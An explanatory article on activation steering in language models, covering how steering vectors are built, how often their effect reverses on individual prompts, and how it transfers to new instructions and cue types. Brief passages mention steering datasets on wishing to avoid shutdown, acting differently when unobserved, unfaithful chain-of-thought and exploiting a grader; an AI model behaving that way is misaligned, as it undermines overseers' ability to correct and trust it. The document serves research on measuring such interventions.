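# Testing whether a steering effect in a language model holds across prompts: how many prompts are enough and how to choose them

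## What is a steering effect, and what does it mean to replicate it across prompts?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal numbers while it runs. The user's text and the model's weights, the parameters that training produced, stay the same. Researchers have used the method to make chat models more or less sycophantic, and quicker or slower to refuse a request. A steering effect is the resulting change in behaviour. Each observation of the effect comes from one prompt, but people nearly always want to make a wider claim, such as that the intervention makes the model less sycophantic whatever you ask it. Cross-prompt replication tests that wider claim by repeating the same intervention, with every setting fixed, on prompts that weren't used to find or tune it. In practice, the word "replication" covers at least five different experiments, which support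 different conclusions.

### How a steering vector works

A prompt is the text that a model receives. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the lists based on the surrounding tokens, so partway up the stack the list for "bank" depends on whether the sentence is about rivers or money. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice often involves a random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a Meta model used in several of the main steering studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation (Braun,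 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

A steering vector is a direction in that 4,096-dimensional space. One widely used recipe for finding one, contrastive activation addition, comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that displays the behaviour and one that displays its opposite. A typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the behaviour is a preference for the quick reward. The experimenter runs the model on the question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and records the activation at that letter each time. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels most of what the two texts share (which is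 nearly everything) and leaves a difference that ought to reflect the choice. Averaging over many questions then washes out the peculiarities of each:

$$s^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a^{l}(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a^{l}(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th question, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the answers with and without the behaviour, $a^{l}$ is the activation at layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of questions. To steer, the experimenter multiplies the vector by a number $\lambda$, the steering strength, and adds it to the activation at the chosen layer as the model runs:

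$$a^{l} \;\mapsto\; a^{l} + \lambda\, s^{l}$$

A positive strength pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative one pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) gives a general form of the same addition, for a vector from any source, and contrasts it with writing the request into the prompt.

The two runs also differ in their answer letter. If the impatient answer were always (B), the average would pick up "B rather than A" along with impatience. To avoid this, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomises which letter goes with the behaviour.

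Keeping every setting fixed includes adding the vector at the same token positions, since changing the positions changes the intervention even if the vector and its strength stay the same. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues describe adding it at the last token position. Strengths are also not directly comparable between papers, because vectors differ in length. Panickssery and colleagues mostly use strengths of 1 and −1, while *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports results at 20, 25 and 30. Papers also call the steering strength the "multiplier" or "coefficient". *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls it the "steering factor", and uses "steering vector" for the whole method and "steering direction" for the vector itself.

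### The per-prompt effect

The steering effect on a prompt is the score with steering minus the score without it. When a grader scores the model's free-text answers, one answer with steering and one without give too noisy an estimate, so the experimenter averages over several of each.

In this invented example, a vector is meant to make answers more candid, and a grader scores candour from 0 to 10. On prompt A, four unsteered answers score 3, 4, 2 and 3, a mean of 3, and four steered answers score 6, 5, 7 and 6, a mean of 6. The per-prompt effect is the difference, +3. On prompt B the mean rises from 7 to 7.5, an effect of +0.5. On prompt C it falls from 6 to 5, an effect of −1. C is called an anti-steerable prompt because steering moved the behaviour the wrong way, and published tests have found such prompts. The average effect over the three prompts is about +0.8, which describes none of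 them well. It matters that each effect is calculated within a single prompt. Comparing the steered answers to A with the unsteered answers to B would give −1, mostly because B draws candid answers even without steering.

Multiple-choice questions let researchers measure a steering effect without sampling. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts to a probability. Tan and colleagues take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect as the change in that gap when steering is turned on. Tan and colleagues instead measure the gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line, and call its slope the steerability. A prompt that responds well to a negative push but hardly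 at all to a positive one would score well on the slope and poorly on the simple change, so the two groups' counts of anti-steerable prompts are closely related but not quite equivalent.

What counts as an improvement also depends on the score. A logit gap nearly always moves at least slightly, in one direction or the other, and can do so without changing the model's answer, while a yes-or-no score often stays the same. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, which steers a model towards answers that follow the supplied context, reports the share of its 137 test items that steering helped and the share it hurt. At strength 20 those shares are 10.2% and zero, which means 14 items improved, none got worse, and 123 had no change in score. Someone who drew three of these items at random would most likely see no change on any of them, even though the vector works by the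 paper's standard.

### Five experiments that go by the name of replication

Repeating a steering experiment can show different things, depending on what the experimenter changes. The examples below all start from the question about choosing between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

| What changes | Example | Claim that success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Run the same question twenty more times | The effect on this prompt is not an accident of sampling |
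| The wording | Ask whether the model would take $10 today or wait seven days for $100 | The effect does not hang on one phrasing of this question |
| The question | Offer a small cake now or a larger one later | Steering shifts this behaviour across questions of this kind |
| The surrounding instruction | Put a line before the question telling the model to plan for the long term | The effect survives instructions like the ones tried |
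| The domain or language | Ask about pension saving, or ask the original question in German | The effect reaches material unlike that from which the vector came |

Each row has a different prompt population, meaning the full range of prompts that the claim is supposed to cover. In the first row that range is a single prompt, so fresh samples are not cross-prompt replication, though the literature sometimes calls them replications. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) performs 16 "steering replications" for each model variant, each with 6 steered and 6 unsteered outputs for each of 20 prompts. That makes 1,920 steered outputs per variant, but they all come from the same 20 prompts, so the 16 replications are not 16 new tests of whether steering works on prompts in general. The design is reasonable for the paper's own purpose, which is to compare how well an automated investigator can interpret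 steered outputs from differently trained models.

A paraphrase is the smallest change that counts as a new prompt. If the effect holds across paraphrases, it doesn't depend on one particular wording. But that is very little evidence about other questions, because ten paraphrases of the money question are all still about 10 dollars and 100 dollars.

Most published steering results belong in the third row. Panickssery and colleagues test each behaviour on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions in the same format as the questions that produced the vector; Braun and colleagues use 500 per behaviour. A claim like "the vector increases impatience" needs at least this kind of replication, but the population of prompts is still narrower than the claim suggests. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues draw on a collection of 1,000 questions per behaviour written by a language model, so a random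 sample represents the two-option questions that model produces, not prompts like a user's rambling request for advice about a loan.

In most other writing, "prompt" means everything the model receives, but Tan and colleagues use it for the instructions around the question and call the question itself the "input". For a behaviour such as believing that no human is watching, they insert a line telling the model that it is, or is not, under observation, either in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or before the user's question. They describe this as generalising over different prompts as opposed to different inputs. A vector can generalise across instructions but not across questions, or the reverse, so a reader who sees "generalises across prompts" has to find out which the writer means.

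For the last row, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) illustrates how the unit of counting should follow the claim. The experiment covers 12 languages with three random seeds and finds a mean gain of 5.29 percentage points over the unsteered model. For the significance test, the paper averages over the seeds and treats each language as one observation. The sample size is therefore 12, regardless of how many questions were asked, and this is correct if the claim is about languages. Each seed redraws the questions used to compute the steering vectors, so the vectors change from run to run. Success across seeds is better evidence that vectors made this way tend to help than that any one vector does. Only a repeat with the vector held constant is cross-prompt replication in the strict sense.

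*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested steering vectors from one dataset or type of cue on others, and found that the effect depended mainly on the setting where the vector was applied and less on the setting it came from. If that pattern is general, success in one new domain is mostly evidence about that domain.

A sixth usage of "replication" is not in the table because the prompts need not change. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a "cross-model replication", repeating the steering of joy on other models. The effect was +0.549 on the original model, +0.415 on a second, and +0.022 on a third, where the confidence interval includes zero. This tests whether the effect holds across models, and testing more models does not make up for testing too few prompts.

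### What each prompt was for

Prompts can have three roles in a steering experiment. The experimenter computes the steering vector from extraction prompts and uses tuning prompts to choose the layer, the strength or the method. Test prompts are used in neither step, and the final result is measured only on them. Tan and colleagues split each dataset this way, using 40% of the questions to compute the vector, 10% to make choices such as the layer, and 50% to measure the result.

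Test prompts are easier to mix up with tuning prompts than with extraction prompts. Panickssery and colleagues kept their 50 questions per behaviour out of extraction, but used them both to choose the best layer and to measure how well it did. Calling the questions "held-out" is therefore misleading about the layer, though accurate about the vector. Braun keeps 250 extraction prompts and 500 test prompts strictly separate, but takes layer 13 from Tan and colleagues, who draw on the same collection of questions. Some of his test questions may therefore have been among their tuning questions. Any leak is probably trivial because one layer is fixed for all behaviours, but the example shows how borrowing a setting from another paper can let test prompts influence tuning.

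Selecting prompts is also a form of tuning. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds each vector from about 50 pairs and uses a set of context prompts only if steering a behaviour visibly changes that behaviour on those prompts, by at least 1.5 times the largest effect on any other behaviour. This screen is sensible for a study of side effects, which needs prompts where the main effect occurs, but prompts selected this way can't also be used as evidence that it occurs.

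Extraction prompts and test prompts also have different sample size requirements. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 randomly drawn examples varied widely from draw to draw, while vectors from 200 to 500 examples were almost identical (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). A few hundred extraction prompts were thus enough to produce a stable vector in their setting. The effect of a stable vector can still vary from prompt to prompt, and the number of test prompts needed to detect that variation must be calculated separately.

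### The 3/3 result

In informal reports of steering, experimenters often say only that they tried three prompts and that steering improved the score on all three. We call this type of report a 3/3 result, and the term does not refer to any particular paper's finding.

Reporting that a steering effect appeared on 3/3 prompts omits most of the distinctions above. It doesn't show whether the prompts were three paraphrases of one question, three questions from one dataset, or the same question under three system messages. It also doesn't show whether they were test prompts or the prompts on which somebody adjusted the strength until the outputs looked right, in which case all three agree partly because the tuning continued until they did. The fraction omits the size of the effect too. Per-prompt effects of +0.1, +0.1 and +0.1 give 3/3, and so do +3, +3 and +3, while the candour example above,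 with an average of +0.8, gives 2/3.

The prompts themselves may suit the vector unusually well. Someone who wants to demonstrate a candour vector will naturally choose questions where candour matters, and can easily find three. The Alignment Forum post *experiments in evaluating steering vectors* observes that some prompts make the completion hard to steer or are unrelated to the behaviour, and that vectors score higher when they fit the prompt's context. It proposes testing on more prompts, which it calls a naive remedy.

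## How much does the effect of steering vary from one prompt to the next?

The effect of steering varies a great deal from one prompt to the next, and it often changes sign. On the multiple-choice questions that researchers have studied most closely, steering vectors that work on average still have the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of prompts. The share is a few percent for some behaviours and around half for others. These figures compare prompts from the same collection and in the same format, so they don't show whether an effect holds under new instructions or on a new topic.

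### The first per-prompt measurements

Early papers on steering vectors mostly reported averages across questions. In 2024, Tan and colleagues examined the effect on each question separately, and they describe their study as the first to do so. They used 40 datasets, most of them about a single attitude or trait, such as an interest in music, a belief that life has no meaning, or a wish to avoid being shut down. They steered two models, Llama 2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5-14B-Chat, which is twice the size and was trained on different data.

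For each question they computed the steerability, the slope introduced earlier. If the logit gap climbs steadily from −3 at strength −1.5 to +3 at strength 1.5, the slope is 2, so each unit of strength adds 2 logits in favour of the behaviour. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable. The method doesn't sample answers, so the differences between questions can't be sampling noise. Using logits doesn't cause the reversals either, because the measure Panickssery and colleagues had used, the probability of the behaviour's answer out of the two options, rises exactly when the logit gap rises.

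Slopes varied widely across questions for every behaviour, and some were negative. For behaviours that were easy to steer, the distribution of slopes tended to have one peak. In a dataset on whether the model would accept a change to an equally neutral goal, most slopes were near a high median, though the spread was still large. Distributions with two peaks were more common among the harder behaviours. In the dataset about preferring quick rewards, the slopes formed two clusters, and hardly any were close to the median. Sometimes one of the clusters was below zero, and in several of the 40 datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

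Badly chosen settings don't explain this. When Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst-performing datasets, they got the same layer as before for almost all of them, and changing the range of steering strengths didn't change the overall pattern. Ranking the datasets by average steerability gives a similar order for Llama and Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means an identical order). The amount of variation within a dataset is less consistent between the two models (a rank correlation of 0.47). A behaviour that is hard to steer in one of these models will therefore probably be hard to steer in the other, but someone who has measured the variation within a dataset on one model should measure it again on the next.

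It is still unclear why some behaviours can't be steered at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that the questions may be too few or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a single direction, or that it may represent what people count as one behaviour as several.

### Answer letters and the words Yes and No

Part of the variation has little to do with the behaviour. Many of the datasets show the model a statement, ask whether the model would say it, and offer "Yes" and "No" as options (A) and (B), in either order. The answer that shows the behaviour can therefore be Yes or No, and can be labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues balanced the extraction questions over these four combinations, but when they grouped questions by combination, average steerability still differed greatly between the groups. They call this steerability bias.

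A hypothetical example shows how such a bias can produce reversals. Suppose that steering shifts the logit gap by $b$ towards the behaviour and by $c$ towards whichever option reads "Yes". The effect is then $b + c$ on questions where Yes shows the behaviour, and $b - c$ on questions where No does. With $b = 1$ and $c = 2$, the effect is +3 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half. The average is +1, even though half of the questions are anti-steerable. A plot of the effects would show two clusters, one below zero, much like the two-humped datasets.

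Language models also prefer certain letters or words even without steering. Subtracting this preference from the score, the usual remedy, doesn't help here because the same constant comes off both the steered and unsteered scores and cancels out in their difference. Balancing the data doesn't solve the problem either, since Tan and colleagues had already balanced theirs.

The bias is towards Yes more often than towards No. The letters show no general pattern. Steering towards B is easier on the dataset about neutral goal changes, while steering towards A is easier on one about self-awareness. The Yes/No difference may also reflect more than the word itself, because "No" shows impatience only when the model is rejecting a patient statement. The comparison is therefore partly between endorsing an impatient statement and rejecting a patient one.

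The letter and the word together explain a large part of the variance between questions in some datasets, but leave most of it unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues suspect that there are more biases of this type that have not yet been found.

### Seven ways of making the vector

Poor extraction prompts could explain why the effect varies. A question with only an answer letter filled in is a rather weak way to evoke a trait like narcissism, and a better prompt might give a more dependable vector. Braun and colleagues tested this on 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2-7B-Chat. They varied three ingredients of the extraction prompt: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples that do or don't display it. At least one ingredient has to be present, because otherwise the positive and negative prompts would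 be identical, so there are seven combinations. They computed a separate vector for each dataset and combination, with the usual 250 extraction questions and 500 test questions. The test questions always had the same plain format, so only the extraction prompts differed between combinations.

All seven kinds of vector had a positive average effect, and none was clearly better than the rest. But across all test questions, 29% to 43% moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of vector. For single datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

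The vectors worked about equally well, even though their directions were surprisingly different. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between vectors from two prompt types ranged from 0.07, which is close to a right angle, to 0.86. Braun's thesis, which extends the same experiments, compares the vectors' effects more closely. When the effects are averaged over each dataset, many pairs of prompt types have a correlation above 0.8. The effects agree much less consistently on single questions, where those of the vector from worked examples alone even correlate negatively with those of many other vectors.

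This suggests that a question isn't anti-steerable in itself. How well steering works overall depends largely on the behaviour, but which questions it shifts in the wrong direction depends much more on the particular vector. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the questions that fail with one vector will also fail with the next.

### What an average hides

An average steering effect of +1 can come from a gain of 1 on every prompt, or from a gain of 3 on two thirds of the prompts and a loss of 3 on the rest. In the second case, deploying the vector would make the behaviour worse for a third of users, and you couldn't tell this from the average.

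The share of reversals says something about the between-prompt spread, the standard deviation of the per-prompt effect over the prompt population. If the effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share below zero is

$$P(\text{effect} < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Running the formula backwards turns a published share into a ratio of spread to mean. The last column below does this for the shares in Braun's thesis.

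| Datasets | Average effect, in logits | Share moved the wrong way | Spread divided by average, if bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% | 1.8 to 5.7 |
| Six least steerable | Near zero, negative for some prompt types | About half | Too large to be useful |

The bell curve is a rough approximation. It fits badly where the effects form two clusters, and the middle row pools behaviours with very different averages, which widens the spread. The column still gives an idea of the scale. Across the whole collection, the spread is about two to six times the average effect, and even for the best behaviours it is about as large as the average effect.

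The top row shows that steering can have a strong average effect without affecting every question the same way. A logit gap is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so adding 2.12 to 3.15 logits multiplies the odds of the behaviour's answer by about 8 to 23. Yet from one in ten to more than one in five questions move the other way. Tan and colleagues also found that datasets with higher average steerability tend to have a larger variance, although the relationship is noisy.

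The baseline for these shares is 50%, not zero. A vector that only raises the logit of the letter A would improve half of the questions and worsen the other half, because the behaviour's answer is at A in half of them. A vector that nudges the gap up or down at random would give the same result. The six least steerable datasets therefore look much as they would if the vector had no connection with the behaviour, although a real effect combined with a large steerability bias, as in the invented example, could look the same. For the other datasets, a share of 30% is much less impressive than "70% success" sounds, because an irrelevant vector already scores 50%. For the same reason, three successes in a row are weak evidence, even before considering how the three prompts were chosen.

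In one respect, though, the shares make steering look worse than it is, because any fall in the logit gap counts as a reversal, even one from 5 to 4.9. The share of users who would notice worse behaviour must therefore be smaller than the share of anti-steerable questions, and could be much smaller. For many of the questions that count as successes, the gap also rose too little for anyone to notice.

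### What predicts a reliable vector

In his thesis, which he finished in 2025 and posted in February 2026, Braun tries to explain why steering is much more reliable for some behaviours than for others. He starts from the fact that a steering vector is an average of activation differences, which can be computed even when those differences have little in common.

His first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector that results from them. Datasets with higher agreement have larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and the rank correlations over the 36 datasets are statistically significant. A related measurement gives an idea of the numbers. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference for question $i$, $s$ is the average of all the differences, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\Delta_i$ and $s$, it follows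 that

$$\lVert s \rVert = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

Differences partly cancel when they point in different directions, so the vector is shorter than the differences averaged to make it. Braun finds that a typical difference is about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Because the differences within a dataset have roughly similar lengths, these ratios correspond to an average cosine between the differences and the vector of about 0.5 in the best datasets and below 0.25 in the worst. Even for the behaviours that steer best, a typical question's difference is therefore about 60 degrees away from the direction the experimenter adds.

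The second predictor is separation. Braun projects the activations for behaviour-showing answers and for opposite answers onto the line along which the vector points, and asks how far apart the two groups lie compared with their own widths:

$$d' = \frac{\lvert \text{mean}_{+} - \text{mean}_{-} \rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}_{+} + \text{var}_{-})}}$$

In the steerable datasets, the two groups of activations are tightly clustered and do not overlap. In the others they overlap heavily, so a shift that moves one activation into the other group may be too small for a nearby one, or unnecessary because that one was already there. Datasets with a higher $d'$ tend to have larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

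Both findings fit a simple explanation. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so it can work across prompts only if the model represents the behaviour in roughly the same way whatever the question. Braun considered an alternative explanation, that the differences vary too much in length for one steering strength to suit every prompt, but found little support for it because the relative variation in length is similar for reliable and unreliable behaviours.

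One of his robustness checks is weaker than it looks. He also measured separation along directions that a linear classifier had learned from the activations, and found that even the less steerable datasets separate almost completely. But he fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each, then measured separation on the same activations. When each example has more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups, whatever the labels mean. The result along the steering direction is less affected by this problem because that direction is just the difference between two averages.

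An experimenter can compute both predictors from the extraction prompts before running any test, so they can serve as an early warning. However, the evidence for them comes from only 36 data points on one model, and they rank behaviours, not prompts. A low $d'$ suggests that steering will have the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts, but it doesn't identify which ones.

### Steering towards correct answers

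In all of these experiments, the vector only has to shift a choice between two attitudes. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) suggests that making a model reason correctly is harder. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, to solve a puzzle based on the number round of the television game Countdown. The model gets six numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes out its search step by step, including where it backtracks, and ends with a formula that is either right or wrong. It solves about 71% of the puzzles.

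By the end of the search, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations could rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues tried to get more correct answers by adding the classifier's direction to the activations. They also tried a standard contrastive vector and a vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely.

None of the three helped consistently. When they steered the model's attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) on 256 problems, the contrastive vector corrected 5 wrong answers and made 4 right answers wrong. The optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. The classifier's direction, applied to all the heads at once, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Even the best of these results is no evidence of a gain, because if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, eight changes would split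 at least as unevenly as 5 to 3, in either direction, about 73% of the time. On 512 problems, they also compared steering once, before the first calculation, with steering before every calculation and at further points. More frequent steering changed more answers, and mainly increased the number that got worse.

Most results stayed the same, as often happens with a right-or-wrong score; the contrastive vector left 247 of the 256 unchanged. If the model solves 71% of the problems without steering, then steering can fix about 74 answers and break about 182, so a vector that disturbed the model at random could easily break more answers than it fixed.

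This result comes from a tiny model and one puzzle, so it may not carry over to a general language model. Nwadike and colleagues first used 256 or 512 problems to decide whether an effect was worth testing on the full set of about 16,000, and a screen of that size would miss a gain of half a percentage point. Reversals don't always occur with right-or-wrong scores. The context-grounding study described earlier had none at one of its steering strengths.

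### Free text and larger models

Most of the per-prompt evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, but most people who steer a model want to change what it writes. Tan and colleagues chose multiple choice because it gives an unambiguous score, and they cite earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally agreed with free-text results. That agreement is between overall tendencies, so it doesn't show that steering has the opposite of its intended effect on the same prompts, or on the same number of prompts, in both formats.

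A larger comparison in free text comes from Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, a newer Meta model, towards 50 behaviours in five categories, with 1,000 evaluation prompts for each behaviour, and had GPT-4.1 score every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. For comparison, they simply told the same model to play the part. They give averages for four of the categories:

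| Category | Examples | Steering | Telling the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results in the fifth category, style and format, were inconsistent. Steering produced double spacing well enough, but for capital letters it often did worse than simply asking the model for them. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has, but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate Marie Curie.

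The differences between behaviours are large, but their exact order is uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner, which is nearly the reverse of the table. Only the low scores for public figures appear in both analyses. Steered answers were also less coherent than prompted ones, averaging 49.3 against about 88, and their relevance to the question fell to 44.0, about half the score for prompted answers. Some of the answers that score highly for a trait presumably don't address the user's question.

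The study leaves open how much the effect of steering varies between prompts. The table compares the steered model with a model given an instruction, not with the unsteered model, so it contains no per-prompt effects in the sense used here. A chat model is fairly agreeable even without steering, so a high agreeableness score may have little to do with the steering vector. The category averages also hide any reversals on individual prompts.

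Bas and Novak also tried to predict which behaviours would steer well. Over their 50 behaviours, the distance between positive and negative activations had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.045). This seems to conflict with Braun's result, but the two studies measured different things. Braun divided the distance by the width of the groups to get $d'$ and related that to the change that steering causes, while Bas and Novak related the distance alone to the final score. Braun's predictor may well work in free text too, but multiple-choice results from one model are not enough to assume so.

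The other gap is model size. The shares of anti-steerable questions come from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, released in 2023 and early 2024. Tan and colleagues added Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B to one analysis and found that largely the same behaviours have high average steerability in all the models. Behaviours that are hard to steer in smaller models are therefore likely to stay hard to steer at 70 billion parameters. The finding is weaker evidence about how many individual prompts shift opposite to the intended direction, because variation within a dataset carried over less well even between the 7 and 14 billion parameter models.

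These figures could rise or fall in a newer model writing free text. They might fall because there would be no answer letters to bias the model, and because a larger model might represent some behaviours more cleanly, a possibility that Bas and Novak mention. But real requests differ from each other far more than questions from a single template do, and random sampling and the grader both add noise. Reversals are common enough in the existing work that an experimenter testing such a model should look for them, but should measure how often they occur rather than assume the rate is still one third.

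## Does a steering effect carry over to new instructions, topics and languages?

A steering effect often persists when the instructions around a question, its topic or its language change, but it can become much stronger or weaker. In tests of these changes, the size of the effect depended heavily on the setting where researchers applied the vector, and a vector made in another setting often worked about as well as one made for that setting. Testing many prompts of one kind therefore gives a poor idea of how large the effect will be on another kind.

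### New instructions around the same questions

Tan and colleagues changed the instructions by adding lines that encourage or discourage the behaviour, like the earlier one about being under observation. For the dataset about quick rewards, the discouraging line is "You are not myopic; you consider long-term outcomes in your planning."

They tested four changes of setting. In two, they extracted the vector from questions with no added line and applied it where the user's text encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they extracted it under a system message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it where the user's text did the opposite.

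Behaviours that were easy to steer with the plain prompt mostly remained easy. The rank correlation between steerability in the original and changed settings was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But a rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if every effect fell by half. The effects did shrink on average, particularly for Qwen, and some datasets moved a long way up or down. The variance between questions was less predictable, with rank correlations of 0.535 for Llama and 0.341 for Qwen, so an experimenter who needs that variance under a new instruction has to measure it there.

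A smaller effect under a new instruction has two possible causes. The vector may fit the new setting badly, or the model may be hard to steer there with any vector. To tell these apart, Tan and colleagues define relative steerability. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the vectors extracted in settings $A$ and $B$, and let $s(v, D_B)$ be the average slope when the vector $v$ steers the questions in setting $B$:

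$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Suppose a vector for impatience has a slope of 2 on plain questions and 0.8 when the user tells the model to think long-term. If a vector extracted under that instruction also has a slope of 0.8, the relative steerability is 1. The original vector works as well there as the new one, and its slope fell because the instruction made the model harder to steer. If the new vector has a slope of 1.6, the relative steerability is 0.5, because the original vector has only half the effect of the new one. Tan and colleagues rescale all the vectors to the same length, because a longer vector would otherwise look better. They also leave out cases with a baseline steerability below 0.25, where the ratio would be mostly noise.

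Vectors transfer less well between settings in which the unsteered model behaves differently. Relative steerability tends to fall as the difference in the unsteered logit gap grows, although the rank correlations are weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Transfer probably drops because an instruction that changes the model's behaviour also changes the activations used to compute the vector. Consistent with this, vectors from two settings point in less similar directions when behaviour differs more. These correlations are stronger (−0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen), so differences in behaviour predict the change in the vector's direction better than they predict the loss of effect.

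This is a problem for anyone who hopes to override an instruction by steering. People mostly steer a model towards things it wouldn't otherwise do, and a vector extracted under ordinary conditions tends to fit those cases worst.

### New cues and new subjects

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* changes the content of the prompt. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and it is unfaithful if it leaves out something that determined the answer. The researchers added a cue pointing to a wrong option to multiple-choice questions, so that the model might follow the cue without mentioning it. The four cues were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of XML metadata, a hint about exploiting the grader, and an unethical insider tip. The steering vector was meant to make the model mention the cue in its reasoning, and the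 researchers used another model, GPT-5 nano, to judge whether it did.

The questions came from the datasets GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). The researchers tried all four cues on GPQA, but only the Stanford cue on MMLU and BBH. They steered Google's Gemma-3 4B and 12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 9B, with 129 to 165 test questions per setting. The models always output the most likely next token, so the differences don't come from random sampling.

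On each question, steering can convert an answer that didn't mention the cue into one that does, make an answer regress from a mention to none, or change nothing. The effect is the share converted minus the share that regressed. These are the results for Gemma-3 12B when the vector came from the same setting as the test questions:

| Test questions | Cue | Converted | Regressed | Effect, in percentage points |
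|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Stanford professor | 29% | 3% | +26 |
| BBH | Stanford professor | 13% | 3% | +10 |
| GPQA | Stanford professor | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| GPQA | XML metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| GPQA | Grader hint | 15% | 15% | +1 |
| GPQA | Unethical tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |

(The effects differ slightly from the subtraction in places because of rounding.)

With the same cue, the effect on MMLU was more than four times the effect on GPQA. Without steering, the model mentioned the cue on 62% of the MMLU questions and 55% of the GPQA questions, so a lack of room for improvement on GPQA doesn't explain the gap. Steering added a mention to about three quarters of the MMLU answers that lacked one and about half of those on GPQA. The relative difference in regressions was much larger, with steering removing the mention from about 5% of the MMLU answers that already had one and 29% of those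 on GPQA. The grader hint is a more extreme case, where steering changed about 30% of the answers but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

The method used to make the vector made little difference. On MMLU, vectors from all four methods tested had effects between +24 and +28 points for Gemma-3 12B. One method optimised the vector towards a fixed sentence about considering the hints in the problem, which didn't mention any particular cue.

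The results were essentially null for the two smaller models. Across the four cues on GPQA, effects ranged from −7 to +2 points for Gemma-3 4B and from −4 to +6 for Qwen-3.5 9B. With the Stanford cue on BBH and MMLU, effects were near zero for both models. Changing the steering strength made little difference, apart from a marginal gain for Qwen at the highest of the three strengths. These results help show whether the method works on small models, but not whether its effects transfer, because there was hardly any effect to transfer.

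For each model, the researchers tested the vector from each of four cues on the other three cues, using GPQA. They also tested the vector from each of three datasets on the other two, using the Stanford cue. Vectors from different sources had similar effects in the same test setting. The effect of a transferred vector correlated closely with the effect of the test setting's own vector (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

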